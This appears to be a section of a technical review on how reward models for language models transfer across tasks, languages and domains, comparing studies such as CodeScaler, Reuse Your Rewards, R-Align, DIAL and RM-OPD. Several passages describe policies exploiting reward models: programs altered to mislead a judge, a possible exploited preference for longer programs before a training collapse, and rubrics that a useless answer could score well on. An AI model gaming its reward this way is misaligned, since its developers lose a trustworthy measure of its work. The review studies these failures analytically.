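The general Skywork model raised the smaller policy's average by 4.4 points, compared with 12.1 for unit tests. AceCodeRM came closer than Skywork to matching the unit tests with both policies, although it scores lower on RM-Bench's code pairs. CodeScaler, which started as the same Skywork model, did better than the unit tests.

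Not all of CodeScaler's lead over Skywork comes from the reward model. Zhu and colleagues also changed how the reward was calculated. They accepted only responses with a single block of code, checked that the code was valid Python syntax or the equivalent, and replaced anything that failed with an empty program. For a program $c$ that answers problem $q$, the reward became

$$R'(q,c) = \begin{cases} \ln\!\big(1 + e^{r(q,c)}\big) & \text{if } c \text{ is valid} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

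The logarithm is always positive, so a valid program gets a higher reward than an invalid one. The raw scores don't guarantee this, because Bradley–Terry training sets no zero point and an invalid program can score higher than a valid one.

Zhu and colleagues tested these changes separately by adding them to the original Skywork model. It then averaged about 32.0 across its four results, compared with 29.3 without the changes and 38.6 for CodeScaler with them. On this estimate, the checks and the new formula account for 2.7 points of the 9.2-point difference, and the better reward model for the other 6.6. Zhu and colleagues don't report results for CodeScaler without the changes, so the split could be different if the two improvements reinforce each other.

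A difference of 6.6 points is surprisingly large for two models that perform so similarly on ordinary test pairs. In tests by Paul and colleagues, CodeScaler-8B was clearly better than Skywork only on programs altered to mislead a judge. Training a policy tends to produce misleading programs if the reward model scores them highly, so accuracy on the altered programs may better predict training results. This explanation is plausible but not established, since it rests on only one such pair of models.

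CodeScaler also had an advantage that a transferred model normally wouldn't. Its training pairs came from Qwen3-8B-Base as that model learned to solve the same 24,000 problems, so the prompts and responses resembled CodeScaler's training data. The 6.6 points are therefore best treated as a rough transfer gap for Skywork, measured in correct programs instead of ranked pairs.

The same overlap affects the comparison with unit tests, because CodeScaler was trained on the results of those tests. However, it also beat unit tests on two other problem collections, KodCode and rStarCoder, by an average of 0.6 to 2.2 points. The tests for both collections were less reliable because language models helped generate them.

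The reliability of the tests used to label a reward model's training data also matters. Zhu and colleagues trained another version of CodeScaler on programs labelled by KodCode's less reliable tests, then used it to train a policy on rStarCoder. That policy averaged 21.2% over the three benchmarks they report, compared with 23.7% for the policy trained with the original CodeScaler and 22.0% for one trained with rStarCoder's own tests instead of a reward model.

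### A collapse on a larger problem set

A learned reward is most useful for problems that have no tests. Zhu and colleagues had a language model write 20,000 such problems, added them to the original 24,000 and trained Qwen3-8B-Base again. The average score with CodeScaler rose from 38.56 to 39.60, a modest gain for nearly twice as many problems.

With Skywork, training collapsed, with responses becoming extremely long and their reward scores falling rapidly. The best version of the policy before the collapse averaged 30.98. With AceCodeRM, training didn't collapse, but the policy's performance declined steadily, and the reported average is 32.43.

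In overoptimisation, as usually described, the reward model's score keeps rising while quality falls. In the Skywork collapse both fell, so the policy wasn't successfully exploiting the reward model by the end. It may have first exploited a preference for longer programs and then become unstable, but the reported results aren't enough to confirm this. AceCodeRM's steady decline looks more like ordinary overoptimisation, although its scores would also need to have risen.

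The figure of 30.98 is also somewhat favorable to Skywork, because Zhu and colleagues had benchmarks with tests and could use them to pick the best version. A team without such tests would see the responses getting longer but might not know which earlier version was best.

### Selecting programs instead of training on them

Skywork does much better when it only selects programs. The next table compares the average results of best-of-8 selection and of training Qwen3-8B-Base.

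| Reward model | Best-of-8 | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2 8B | 41.17 | 29.33 |
| AceCodeRM-7B | 40.48 | 33.19 |
| CodeScaler-1.7B | 38.16 | 35.40 |
| CodeScaler-4B | 39.82 | 37.20 |
| CodeScaler-8B | 44.15 | 38.56 |

The two columns aren't comparable with each other, because a different language model wrote the programs for selection. Within each column, though, the order is quite different. CodeScaler-1.7B is the worst of the five at selection, but training with it gives a better policy than training with Skywork or AceCodeRM. The syntax checks and the new formula explain only part of this, since Skywork reached about 32.0 with them and CodeScaler-1.7B reached 35.4. (Another table in the paper gives CodeScaler-8B 42.88 instead of 44.15 for selection, which is still the best result.)

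The results probably depend on which model wrote the programs. In Zhu and colleagues' main selection tests, the candidates came from ReasonFlux-Coder-7B, whose programs CodeScaler had not been trained on. In the training experiments, the candidates came from the model that had supplied CodeScaler's training pairs. A small reward model that has learned to detect one policy's typical mistakes could be very useful for training that policy and much less useful for judging another.

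A reward model that selects from only eight programs also has few chances to pick one it badly overrates. On HumanEval-X, a benchmark in five programming languages, 26.3% of Qwen3-8B's programs were correct on average. Selecting the highest-scoring of eight raised this to 30.0% with Skywork and 30.7% with CodeScaler. For choosing among a few answers, an off-the-shelf general model may therefore be nearly as good as one trained for the task.

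### Agents in unfamiliar environments

An agent is a language model that completes a task over many steps, such as by using software tools. To help an agent handle unfamiliar tasks, a developer can retrain the policy or keep it fixed and train a reward model to guide it. In *AgentRM*, Xia, Fan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned each kind of model on one agent environment and tested it on others. They found that fine-tuning the reward model was more robust than fine-tuning the policy.

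There is good reason to expect this, because retraining a policy changes every action it takes, and behavior that suits one environment may be useless or harmful in another. A reward model used for selection only chooses among actions the original policy is already likely to take. If its scores are meaningless in the new environment, the agent should do about as well as if it picked at random from its own candidates. A reward model that scores bad actions higher can still make results worse.

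The approach also takes more compute each time the agent runs, because the policy has to write several candidates for the reward model to compare. Xia and colleagues used best-of-N and beam search, which scores partial attempts and continues only the best ones. They didn't use the reward model for reinforcement learning. Their result is therefore evidence that a reward model can transfer between agent tasks under fairly mild optimisation. The collapse with Skywork is a reason not to assume the same would hold in training.

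### Reusing a reward model in another language

The best results come from changing the language while keeping the task the same. In *Reuse Your Rewards*, Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) trained a separate reward model for each of six languages on human ratings of summaries. They used each one to improve a summariser in every language, through either reinforcement learning or best-of-64. All the models started from mT5-XL, a multilingual language model with 3.7 billion parameters.

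They measured success by win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge preferred the improved summariser's output to the original's. A win rate of 50% means no improvement. The table gives results for English and Spanish summaries. Humans judged the reinforcement learning outputs, and PaLM-2-L, a large language model, judged the best-of-64 outputs.

| Reward model's language | English, trained (people) | Spanish, trained (people) | English, best-of-64 (PaLM-2-L) | Spanish, best-of-64 (PaLM-2-L) |
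|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 64.4 | 64.2 | 50.8 | 63.0 |
| English | 61.4 | 65.9 | 55.5 | 66.1 |
| Spanish | 58.7 | 62.7 | 51.2 | 62.4 |
| Russian | 61.9 | 60.6 | 46.5 | 59.2 |
| Turkish | 63.3 | 64.9 | 52.9 | 62.6 |
| Vietnamese | 66.2 | 64.7 | 48.2 | 60.0 |

The human judges found that every reward model improved both summarisers. For each target language, four of the five foreign reward models did better than the native one. Each figure comes from 250 comparisons and has a standard error of about three points, so these leads could easily be due to chance. The data do support the conclusion that using a foreign reward model instead of the native one led to little or no loss in quality.

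When PaLM-2-L judged best-of-64 outputs, the average win rate over all six languages was 58.7% with native reward models and 58.8% with foreign ones. But 4 of the 30 foreign combinations fell below 50%, all with Russian or Vietnamese reward models and English or German summaries. In English and Spanish, human judges rated best-of-N more favorably than PaLM-2-L did, with a win rate above 50% for every reward model.

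Results for dialogue were less consistent. With best-of-64, human judges preferred the English replies chosen by the Spanish reward model 71.4% of the time, and those chosen by the English one 67.6% of the time. For Spanish replies, the rates were 52.0% with the English reward model and 56.4% with the Spanish one. Each figure comes from only 100 comparisons, so 52.0% can't be distinguished from no improvement.

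Wu and colleagues suggest that a reward model trained in another language may sometimes do better because it is harder to exploit. If a Spanish reward model overrates certain Spanish words, a Spanish policy can learn to use them, but an English policy will rarely write them. To test this, they tried to predict the scores from word counts alone. The counts explained 65% of the variation when reward models scored their own language and 63% when they scored another one. The difference is in the direction they expected but too small to be convincing.

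They also found no sign of overoptimisation, though their tests may have been too mild to cause it. The average log ratio $\log(\pi/\pi_0)$, which measures how far a policy has drifted, stayed below 4.4 for every summariser and below 0.2 for all those writing in Russian.

These experiments changed the prompts and responses but largely kept the criterion, since a good summary has much the same qualities in Spanish as in English. The results show that a reward model can transfer despite large surface changes to the text when the underlying language model handles both versions well and the criterion stays the same. They don't show that a summarisation reward model would be useful for tutoring or code.

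### Accuracy and usefulness across languages

Wu and colleagues also measured how accurately the reward models classified summaries as good or bad. Native models averaged 70.2% and foreign models 66.7%, compared with 59.1% for always guessing the more common label. Despite their lower accuracy, the foreign models were just as useful for best-of-64.

Accuracy didn't help to choose between reward models trained in other languages either. For each target language, Wu and colleagues ranked the source languages by accuracy and again by win rate. Kendall's tau between the two rankings averaged 0.1, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. The Vietnamese reward model, for example, was only 3.4 points more accurate on its own language than always guessing the most common label, but of all the reward models used to train the English summariser, it had the highest win rate with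 human judges.

Accuracy may still matter, since the reward models' accuracies were fairly close together and a little noise can reorder a ranking of six languages. Other factors, such as how strongly each reward model pushed the policy away from its starting point, may have mattered more than the differences in accuracy.

### Benchmark scores as predictors

Across a much wider range of reward models, benchmark accuracy predicts well how good the models are at selecting responses. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose the best of 16 responses on seven tests of mathematics, code, factual knowledge and other skills. The models' average scores on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with their average selection results. Scores on the benchmark's maths questions predicted selection particularly well in both mathematics and code, which fits the evidence that reward models transfer relatively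 well between these two subjects.

Tulu 3 8B SFT, a fairly weak language model, wrote all the responses. Malik and colleagues had also tried stronger models, but too many of those models' 16 responses were right, so the reward models had little to choose between. The correlation could well be lower for the stronger models that developers now use.

Training results were much harder to predict. Malik and colleagues used 17 of their own reward models to train the same Tulu policy with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Before training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. The table groups 14 of the reward models by their starting model and training data, leaving out three with very low benchmark scores.

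| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From Tulu, trained on Tulu pairs (some also on Skywork pairs) | 9 | 60.6 | 51.9 | 60.1 |
| From Tulu, trained on Skywork pairs only | 2 | 66.2 | 49.6 | 57.8 |
| From Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, trained on Tulu pairs (some also on Skywork pairs) | 3 | 71.4 | 55.6 | 55.6 |

The reward models built on Llama had the highest benchmark scores and were the best at selecting outputs, but training with them improved the policy by only 1.5 points on average, compared with 6.0 for the nine reward models in the first row. Benchmark scores among those nine ranged from 49.8 to 68.7, but the trained policies all scored between 59.5 and 60.7, and higher-scoring reward models did not tend to produce better policies. A very low benchmark score was still informative, since training with the reward model that scored 6.1 reduced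 the policy's average to 38.0.

Malik and colleagues conclude that the reward model and the policy should derive from the same trained language model. The mismatch here was small, since Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct are two versions of the same pretrained model. Lowering the drift penalty from 0.05 to 0.0325 didn't remove the problem.

The cause of this result is unknown, and the result comes from one policy and one alternative lineage. Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly prefer text written by the model they started from. Training with a reward model from another lineage might therefore push a policy to imitate the other model's style, but nobody has tested this. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, Skywork came from the same Qwen3 family as the policy and still did worse than AceCodeRM, so a shared family does not guarantee better results.

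The second row is a more direct test of transfer, because its reward models were trained on prompts from a different collection than the policy's. Their results were 2.3 points worse than the first group's. But they were also slightly worse at selection, so Skywork's pairs may simply have been less useful for these tasks.

### When the right choice has the wrong reason

In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) report an even sharper contrast between two generative reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B. The two models' accuracy differed by at most 0.6 points on three benchmarks. The researchers then used each model to train a Qwen3-8B policy on chat prompts. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but only the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, and the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse.

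Generative reward models explain their choices in writing, so the researchers could check whether the reasons behind correct choices were sound. In one example, a person says they froze during a presentation, and the better of two replies is sympathetic. A reward model picks that reply because it has a bulleted list. The choice counts as correct on a benchmark, but a policy trained on such judgments could learn to write lists instead of being sympathetic.

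Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro compare the reward models' reasons with reference explanations. On HelpSteer3, the reasons did not match for 59.0% of RRM-32B's correct choices, compared with 40.0% of Qwen3-14B's. They defined a fidelity score, the share of all pairs for which both the choice and the reason are right, and calculated how well it predicted the trained policies' average results.

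| Benchmark | Correlation with accuracy | Correlation with fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.95 |
| RewardBench 2 (as pairs) | 0.38 | 0.92 |
| PPE-Preference | 0.22 | 0.96 |

Fidelity predicts the outcome of training better than accuracy does, but one reward model, RRM-32B, accounts for much of the difference. The correlations appear to cover only seven reward models. Across all of them, accuracy barely predicts the outcome and fidelity predicts it almost perfectly. For the six other than RRM-32B, the paper's figures give correlations of 0.81, 0.66 and 0.65 with accuracy and 0.90, 0.81 and 0.92 with fidelity. These six are also all versions of Qwen3 with 8 or 14 billion parameters, and two of them had been trained specifically to give reasons that match the references.

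Shared lineage could also explain part of the result, because Qwen3-14B belongs to the same family as the policy. The average result can hide opposite effects on different tasks. One of the 8-billion-parameter reward models raised the policy's average score from 53.9 to 57.6. The policy's score on WildBench, a set of requests from real users, rose from 72.8 to 84.3, but its score on the 2025 AIME mathematics exam fell from 67.6 to 58.3.

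## Methods tested for improving transfer

The most direct way to improve transfer is to collect labels for the target task, as *VersaPRM* and *ContextPRM* did for subjects outside maths. Other methods try to improve transfer with fewer target labels or none. Some change how the reward model is trained, while others give it extra information when it judges, such as a correct answer or a list of criteria. Some published results measure the reward model's accuracy. Others measure the performance of a policy trained with it, which is weaker evidence about the reward model because a policy can improve for many reasons.

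### Keeping the pretrained model's features

A pretrained language model represents many features of text that could help it judge responses. Training it on one preference dataset may replace some of these with features specific to that dataset. Le and colleagues tried to prevent this with a method called representation anchoring.

They tested it in a weak-to-strong setting, which imitates people supervising an AI system more capable than themselves. They split the source data into two halves. A small model, the weak teacher, trains on the original labels of the first half. For each pair in the second half, it then estimates the probability $q$ that the first response is better. A larger model trains only on these estimates. If $p$ is the larger model's own Bradley–Terry probability, its loss on a pair is

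$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{weak}} = -\big[q \log p + (1-q)\log(1-p)\big].$$

Anchoring adds a second term. A frozen copy of the larger model, as it was before this training, reads the same responses. Let $h_t$ be the list of $d$ numbers that represents token $t$ in the final layer of the model in training, and $h_t^0$ the same list in the frozen copy. For a response $y$ of $T$ tokens, the drift is

$$D(x,y) = \frac{1}{Td}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big\lVert h_t - h_t^0 \big\rVert^2,$$

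and the full loss for a pair of responses $y_a$ and $y_b$ is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{weak}} + \lambda\big[D(x,y_a) + D(x,y_b)\big], \qquad \lambda = 10^{-4}.$$

The frozen copy is needed only during training, which takes about 14% longer.

Anchoring raised the reward model's accuracy on the target by an average of 0.9 points across the 24 combinations of source, target and model family. It helped in 17 of them. The mean gain was 1.6 points for transfer between helpfulness datasets and 0.3 between harmlessness datasets.

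Le and colleagues also compared anchoring with simpler ways to limit how much training changes a model. Early stopping ends training when accuracy on held-out source pairs stops improving. A weight penalty discourages changes to the model's weights instead of its representations. Weight interpolation keeps only part of the change that training makes to the weights, in this case 75%. The table gives the accuracy of Llama reward models trained on HelpSteer3.

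| Training | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak labels only | 75.74 | 54.42 | 68.69 |
| Weight interpolation | 75.41 | 57.08 | 69.21 |
| Early stopping | 76.50 | 56.76 | 70.15 |
| Weight penalty | 76.72 | 57.12 | 72.92 |
| Anchoring | 77.60 | 61.15 | 71.82 |
| Original labels, no anchoring | 79.34 | 60.98 | 73.50 |

Anchoring looks clearly better than the alternatives on Anthropic Helpful, although a weaker weight penalty reached 59.12%. But this is close to anchoring's best case, with an average gain of 4.9 points on these two targets compared with 0.6 over the other 22 combinations. Le and colleagues also chose $\lambda$ using this source dataset and model. The smallest of the three values they tried was best or tied for best in all nine tests. They didn't try anything between that value and zero, so an even smaller value may work better.

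Two analyses looked at why anchoring helps. The first measured how far each layer's representations had moved from the pretrained model's. Most of the movement was in the middle and final layers, and anchoring generally reduced it. However, less movement isn't always better. The strongest anchoring kept the representations closest to the original but gave lower accuracy (58.21% on Anthropic Helpful).

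In the second analysis, Le and colleagues froze the trained Llama models and fitted a new linear classifier to their representations, using the original HelpSteer3 labels. With the anchored model's representations, this classifier scored 75.2% on HelpSteer3 and 60.0% on Anthropic Helpful, compared with 71.1% and 55.1% without anchoring. So the anchored representations contain more usable information about preferences. Le and colleagues take this as a sign that anchoring preserved information from pretraining, but they don't report the same test on the original pretrained model, so anchoring could equally have helped the model learn something new.

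Anchoring lowered accuracy on the target in seven of the 24 combinations. Accuracy fell most for the Qwen model trained on HelpSteer3, which scored 59.39% on Anthropic Helpful with ordinary weak labels and 56.82% with anchoring. This was also the only combination in which the anchored model did worse than its weak teacher, which scored 59.43%. Stronger anchoring and anchoring the middle layers both lowered the score further. Using the original labels gave 58.40%, which was also below the score with ordinary weak labels.

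Another result in the paper suggests why. When Le and colleagues relabelled the same HelpSteer3 pairs with the procedure in which the large model writes out reasons and the small one decides, the Qwen model's accuracy on Anthropic Helpful rose to 67.63%. Its accuracy on HelpSteer3 fell to 64.15%. The training prompts and responses hadn't changed, so much of the original shortfall must come from the labels. This looks like criterion shift, and keeping pretrained features can't fix that. (With Llama, the same relabelling gave 62.91%, only 1.9 points more than the original labels.)

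Anchoring also made the reward models slightly better at selecting the best response. The Llama reward models trained on HelpSteer3 picked the best of four UltraFeedback responses 48.9% of the time with anchoring and 45.2% without it, compared with 25% for guessing. Le and colleagues didn't train a policy with these models. They also didn't combine anchoring with the original labels, so it's unknown how anchoring would affect the 5.2-point transfer gap that remains with those labels.

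### Making the source and target look alike

Unlabelled text from the target task is usually easy to get, even when preference labels are not. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* uses this text in a method called DIAL, which is based on the idea that a smaller distance between domains should mean a smaller error on the target task.

DIAL puts two output layers, or heads, on one language model. The reward head produces the usual score and trains on source preferences with the Bradley–Terry loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}$. The critic head gives each response another number, and trains to make that number high for source responses and low for target responses. The language model meanwhile trains to make the critic fail. With $h_\theta$ for the language model's representation of a prompt and response, $c_\psi$ for the critic and $\phi$ for the weights of the reward head, the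 objective is

$$\min_{\theta,\phi}\,\max_{\psi}\;\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}(\theta,\phi) + \mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}\big[c_\psi(h_\theta)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}\big[c_\psi(h_\theta)\big].$$

An additional penalty limits how steeply the critic's output can change, so the difference between the two averages estimates the Wasserstein distance. If the critic can no longer distinguish source representations from target ones, a scoring rule that works on the source is more likely to work on the target.

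The paper tested DIAL on a two-billion-parameter language model in four settings. The first three rows of this table give the reward model's accuracy, and the last gives its rank correlation with human scores.

| Setting | Trained on source | DIAL | Trained on target |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Korean, Thai and Chinese | 0.621 | 0.661 | 0.659 |
| Formal to noisy forum posts | 0.671 | 0.703 | 0.727 |
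| Ten labelled examples to the full dataset | 0.845 | 0.920 | 1.00 |
| Short argument fragments to full essays | 0.508 | 0.556 | 0.855 |

In the first setting, DIAL closes the whole gap without labels in the new languages. This is easier than it sounds, because only the language of the Reddit posts and answers changes. In the third setting, the source and target data come from the same dataset, so it tests learning from few labels more than transfer.

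The essay setting comes closest to a real change of task. The source texts are 10- to 100-word parts of student essays, such as a thesis or a rebuttal, while the target essays are 200 to 600 words long. DIAL closed only about 14% of the gap in this setting. A simpler method did slightly better, with a correlation of 0.562. It uses no target data and keeps training the model to write the preferred source responses while it learns to score them. DIAL led by 0.577 to 0.567 on a second measure of correlation, so the two methods perform about equally.

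DIAL can also match the wrong source and target representations. In the odd-one-out task, suppose every source example has one vegetable among four fruits, and every target example has one fruit among four vegetables. The model could satisfy the critic by matching the source's fruits with either the target's fruits or its vegetables. Only matching them with the vegetables leads to the right answers, but the paper notes that a shortcut can do well on both losses without learning the general concept of an odd one out. More varied target data makes such shortcuts harder.

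Criterion shift is a more basic problem, because the reward model must then distinguish between kinds of text, and DIAL trains the language model to remove the information that distinguishes them.

The paper also reports one test in which the reward model was used to train a policy with reinforcement learning. The policy's newest responses served as the target domain, and the reward model was readapted to them after every pass over the prompts. The prompts were questions that sounded potentially harmful, and the policy had to decide whether to answer or refuse. It improved faster and did better on held-out prompts than a policy trained with a fixed reward model. In this test, the reward model adapted to a shift in responses within one task, and the criterion for judging them stayed the same.

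### Training specialists and combining them

*RM-OPD* measured how much tasks interfere with one another by adding domains one at a time to the training of a 7-billion-parameter generative reward model. The table shows the model's accuracy in each domain, averaged over several benchmarks.

| Training data | Maths | Code | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.70 | 62.93 | 59.91 |
| Maths | 83.87 | 68.57 | 56.25 |
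| Maths and code | 84.71 | 70.50 | 55.73 |
| Maths, code and safety | 81.76 | 71.75 | 75.15 |

Training on maths alone raised accuracy on code by 5.6 points, about half the 11.1 points that a code specialist gained. This is consistent with other evidence that judgments of correctness carry over between maths and code. Training on maths alone also lowered accuracy on safety by 3.7 points. Adding safety data then lowered accuracy on maths by 3 points.

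The method tries to avoid this cost by training in two stages. First, it trains a separate specialist for maths, code and safety with reinforcement learning, rewarding each one for choosing the better response. Then a fresh copy of the starting model, the student, writes its own judgments of pairs from all three domains. The specialist for that domain reads each judgment and assigns a probability to every token the student wrote. With $q_t$ for the specialist's probability of token $t$ and $p_t$ for the student's, the learning signal is

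$$a_t = \log q_t - \log p_t,$$

cut off at 10 in either direction. If the specialist gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the student gave it 0.2, the signal is about 1.1 and training makes that token more likely. A negative signal makes a token less likely. The student therefore gets feedback on each part of its reasoning, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning only tells it whether the final choice was right.

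Two additions to the method improved accuracy. Judgments of maths problems are long and made up 63% of all tokens, so the method reweights the domains to count equally. Without the reweighting, accuracy fell by 3.4 points on code and 2.5 on safety. Showing the specialists written grading criteria that the student doesn't see raised the student's average accuracy by 1.7 points. The student's judgments also became about a quarter longer, so some of that gain may come from more reasoning.

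On 16 tests in the three training domains, the combined reward model averaged 75.4% when built on Qwen2.5-7B and 76.1% when built on a DeepSeek model. Mixed training scored 71.5% and 72.7%, and the specialists, each tested only on its own domain, scored 77.4% and 75.1%. The combined model's advantage over mixed training may partly come from the extra training of three specialists, which the comparison doesn't adjust for.

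These tests measure how well the method combines skills. To measure how well the result transfers, the paper tested the DeepSeek versions on chat and writing, which were not among the three training domains. The figures are again for the reward model.

| Test | Mixed training | RM-OPD |
|---|---|---|
| Chat, pairs | 58.14 | 60.98 |
| Creative writing, best-of-N | 47.02 | 52.32 |
| Professional writing, best-of-N | 45.95 | 52.70 |
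| Creative writing, pairs | 67.72 | 64.96 |

The untrained model scored 59.43% on chat, so mixed training slightly hurt it and RM-OPD helped by 1.6 points. The three chat scores are consistent with a test of 387 comparisons, in which case RM-OPD's gain would be six comparisons. On writing, RM-OPD does better at finding the best of several texts but worse at ordering pairs, so combining specialists in maths, code and safety doesn't reliably produce a better judge of writing. This split can happen if RM-OPD's mistakes are concentrated on fewer prompts, since one mistake is enough to fail a best-of-N item.

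RM-OPD requires labelled pairs in every domain it covers, and someone has to assign each prompt to a specialist. If a specialist is confidently wrong, the student learns the error.

Averaging the specialists' weights would take much less compute, because it needs no second training stage, but the weight interpolation tests by Le and colleagues are a reason for caution. Keeping 75% of the change from training on HelpSteer3 slightly improved transfer for Llama, but keeping 50% reduced accuracy on HelpSteer3 itself from 75.7% to 56.8%. These tests moved a reward model back towards a model that never learned to score, which differs from averaging two working reward models. Still, the drop shows that a reward model with intermediate weights can lose most of its ability, so developers would need to test any merged model on every task it is meant to cover.

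### Giving the reward model a correct answer

Checking whether a chemistry answer matches a known correct answer mostly requires careful reading, while judging it without one requires knowledge of chemistry. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used this difference to build one reward model for many subjects. Its verifier takes as input the question, the last step of the response and a reference answer, then outputs whether the response matches the reference. The reward is either that verdict or the probability the verifier assigns to it. Because the criterion is the same in every subject, changing the subject causes little criterion shift.

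Simple programs can compare answers only when the answers are short and regular. Su and colleagues estimate that such programs can check 60.3% of the maths problems in their exam data and 45.4% of the questions from other subjects. Language models do better. Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o agreed closely on which responses were correct, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) above 0.86 in maths and 0.88 in other subjects. This measures the two judges' agreement, not their accuracy.

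To get a smaller verifier, Su and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B label 160,000 responses, half of them to maths questions, and trained a 7B model on the labels. With one reinforcement learning algorithm, a policy trained with the 7B verifier correctly answered 63.0% of maths questions and 28.1% of questions in other subjects, while a policy trained with rules answered 58.5% and 26.3%. The difference outside maths grew with more data. After 100,000 training examples, accuracy on those questions was 35.0% with the verifier and 16.9% with rules.

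The transfer test used two question collections on which the verifier had not trained. Policies trained with the verifier scored 39.8% on NaturalReasoning and 44.0% on WebInstruct, compared with 29.4% and 33.9% for policies trained with rules. The policies had trained on questions from these collections, so the material was unfamiliar only to the verifier. In a later version of the paper, Su, Yu and colleagues (2026) report that the method's benefits generalise to seven benchmarks outside the training distribution, but this result is also about policies.

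The size of the advantage is uncertain because Qwen2.5-72B graded the policies and had also labelled the verifier's training data. The verifier therefore closely imitates the grader, which favours a policy trained with it over one trained with rules. Su and colleagues also didn't train a verifier on the new collections for comparison, so they couldn't measure the transfer gap. The approach works only for questions with a reference answer. A good explanation for a pupil who asks why dividing by a half doubles a number could take many forms, and matching its last step to a reference would miss most of what makes it good.

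### Giving the reward model a list of criteria

A rubric can describe a good answer without specifying its exact wording. It lists weighted criteria for one question, such as "states the correct unit". The reward model checks whether the response meets each criterion, and a formula combines the results into a score. Because the rubric supplies the standard, the reward model only has to learn to recognize whether a text fits a description.

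Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested how well this skill transfers between science and medicine. Their reward model is a probe on a frozen language model, Qwen3-1.7B. The language model reads the question, the response and one criterion, and its hidden representation $h$ of the last token goes into a linear classifier:

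$$P(\text{criterion met}) = \sigma(u \cdot h + b).$$

Only $u$ and $b$ are trained, using labels from GPT-4o. The table reports macro-F1, which gives equal weight to met and unmet criteria. It also reports the correlation between the probe's combined score for a response and the score based on GPT-4o's labels.

| Trained on | Tested on | Macro-F1 | Correlation of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | Science | 0.754 | 0.720 |
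| Science | Medicine | 0.718 | 0.789 |
| Medicine | Medicine | 0.782 | 0.620 |
| Medicine | Science | 0.702 | 0.580 |

On single criteria, the science probe trails the medical probe by 0.064 on medical rubrics, and the medical probe trails the science probe by 0.052 on science rubrics. These gaps are modest, but the two fields are fairly close and GPT-4o supplied the labels for both. A policy trains on the combined scores, however, and on medical rubrics the science probe's combined scores track GPT-4o's better than the medical probe's do. On science rubrics, the medical probe is worse than the science probe on both single criteria and combined scores.

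Probes also scored lower when the test included answers from sources absent from their training data. Xie and colleagues trained a probe on science answers, and it reached a macro-F1 of 0.835 on science answers from the same sources. When they added answers by two other language models to the test, the macro-F1 was 0.741.

Xie and colleagues also used a science probe to train a policy. The policy's score on science rubrics, as graded by GPT-4o, rose from 0.232 to 0.643, compared with 0.594 for a policy trained with an 8B generative judge that took over ten times as long to compute the rewards. On the 198 multiple-choice questions of GPQA-Diamond, the policy's accuracy rose from 33.5% to 38.8%, or about ten more correct answers. This shows that the policy's new skill carried over to another format, not that the reward model did. As in other experiments, the more accurate reward model produced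 a worse policy. A probe on the 8B model had a macro-F1 of 0.864, but the policy trained with it reached only 0.506. They suspect that the larger probe gave too many responses nearly the same high reward.

A method for repairing medical rubrics appears to transfer to finance and law. In *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a language model write medical tasks with rubrics. They searched each rubric for ways a useless answer could earn a high score, repaired the rubric, and then trained a 27-billion-parameter policy on the tasks. The policy's score on PRBench Hard, a benchmark of finance and law tasks it had not seen, rose by 7.4 points in finance and 5.6 in law. Across both fields it gained 6.6 points, compared with 1.2 for a policy trained without the repairs.

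These are gains in the policy's performance. Experts had written separate rubrics for the finance and law tasks, and the medical rubrics weren't used to grade them. The most likely explanation is that better medical rewards taught the policy general habits, such as giving specific facts instead of just naming the expected topics. Longer answers could also account for some of the gains, because this benchmark, unlike the main medical one, doesn't correct for length.

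### Letting the reward model look things up

When no reference answer exists, a reward model can search for evidence itself. In *OPENREWARD*, Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained a generative reward model to call search tools before choosing between two long answers. To make training pairs, they had a language model answer each question with and without a relevant document, and labelled the answer written with the document as better. This produced 27,000 pairs about encyclopedia topics, scientific research and medicine with no human labelling.

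On new pairs made the same way, the 7B reward model reached 91.3% accuracy. A reward model without tools reached 68.0% after further training on the same pairs, so searching seems to be a large part of the advantage. On two outside benchmarks, PandaLM and RewardBench, the model with tools averaged 78.5%. RM-R1, built on the same language model and trained on 72,000 other pairs, averaged 70.5%, but RRM-7B reached 78.1% without tools after training on 420,000 pairs. Hu and colleagues therefore show that a reward model trained on long, factual answers can still judge ordinary short ones well, since RewardBench's responses average 93 tokens, compared with 582 in the training data. It is unclear how much the tools helped on those benchmarks, because there was no matching model without them.

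### What each method requires

The methods differ most in what a team has to obtain for the new task.

| Method | Needed from the target task | Extra work | Main evidence about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring (Le and colleagues) | Nothing | 14% longer training | Reward model |
| DIAL (*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*) | Unlabelled prompts and responses | Training a critic | Reward model |
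| Combined specialists (*RM-OPD*) | Labelled pairs for each domain it should cover | Training every specialist first | Reward model |
| Verifier (Su and colleagues) | Questions with reference answers | Running a 7B model on each answer | Policy |
| Rubric probe (Xie and colleagues) | A rubric for each question | One reading per criterion | Both |
| Search tools (Hu and colleagues) | Searchable sources | Several searches per judgment | Reward model |

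No study compares these methods on the same source and target, so their gains can't be ranked. But the type of shift narrows the choice. Anchoring and DIAL are suited to cases where the prompts and responses change but the standard for judging them stays the same. If the standard itself changes, the reward model has to be given the new one through labels, a reference answer or a rubric.

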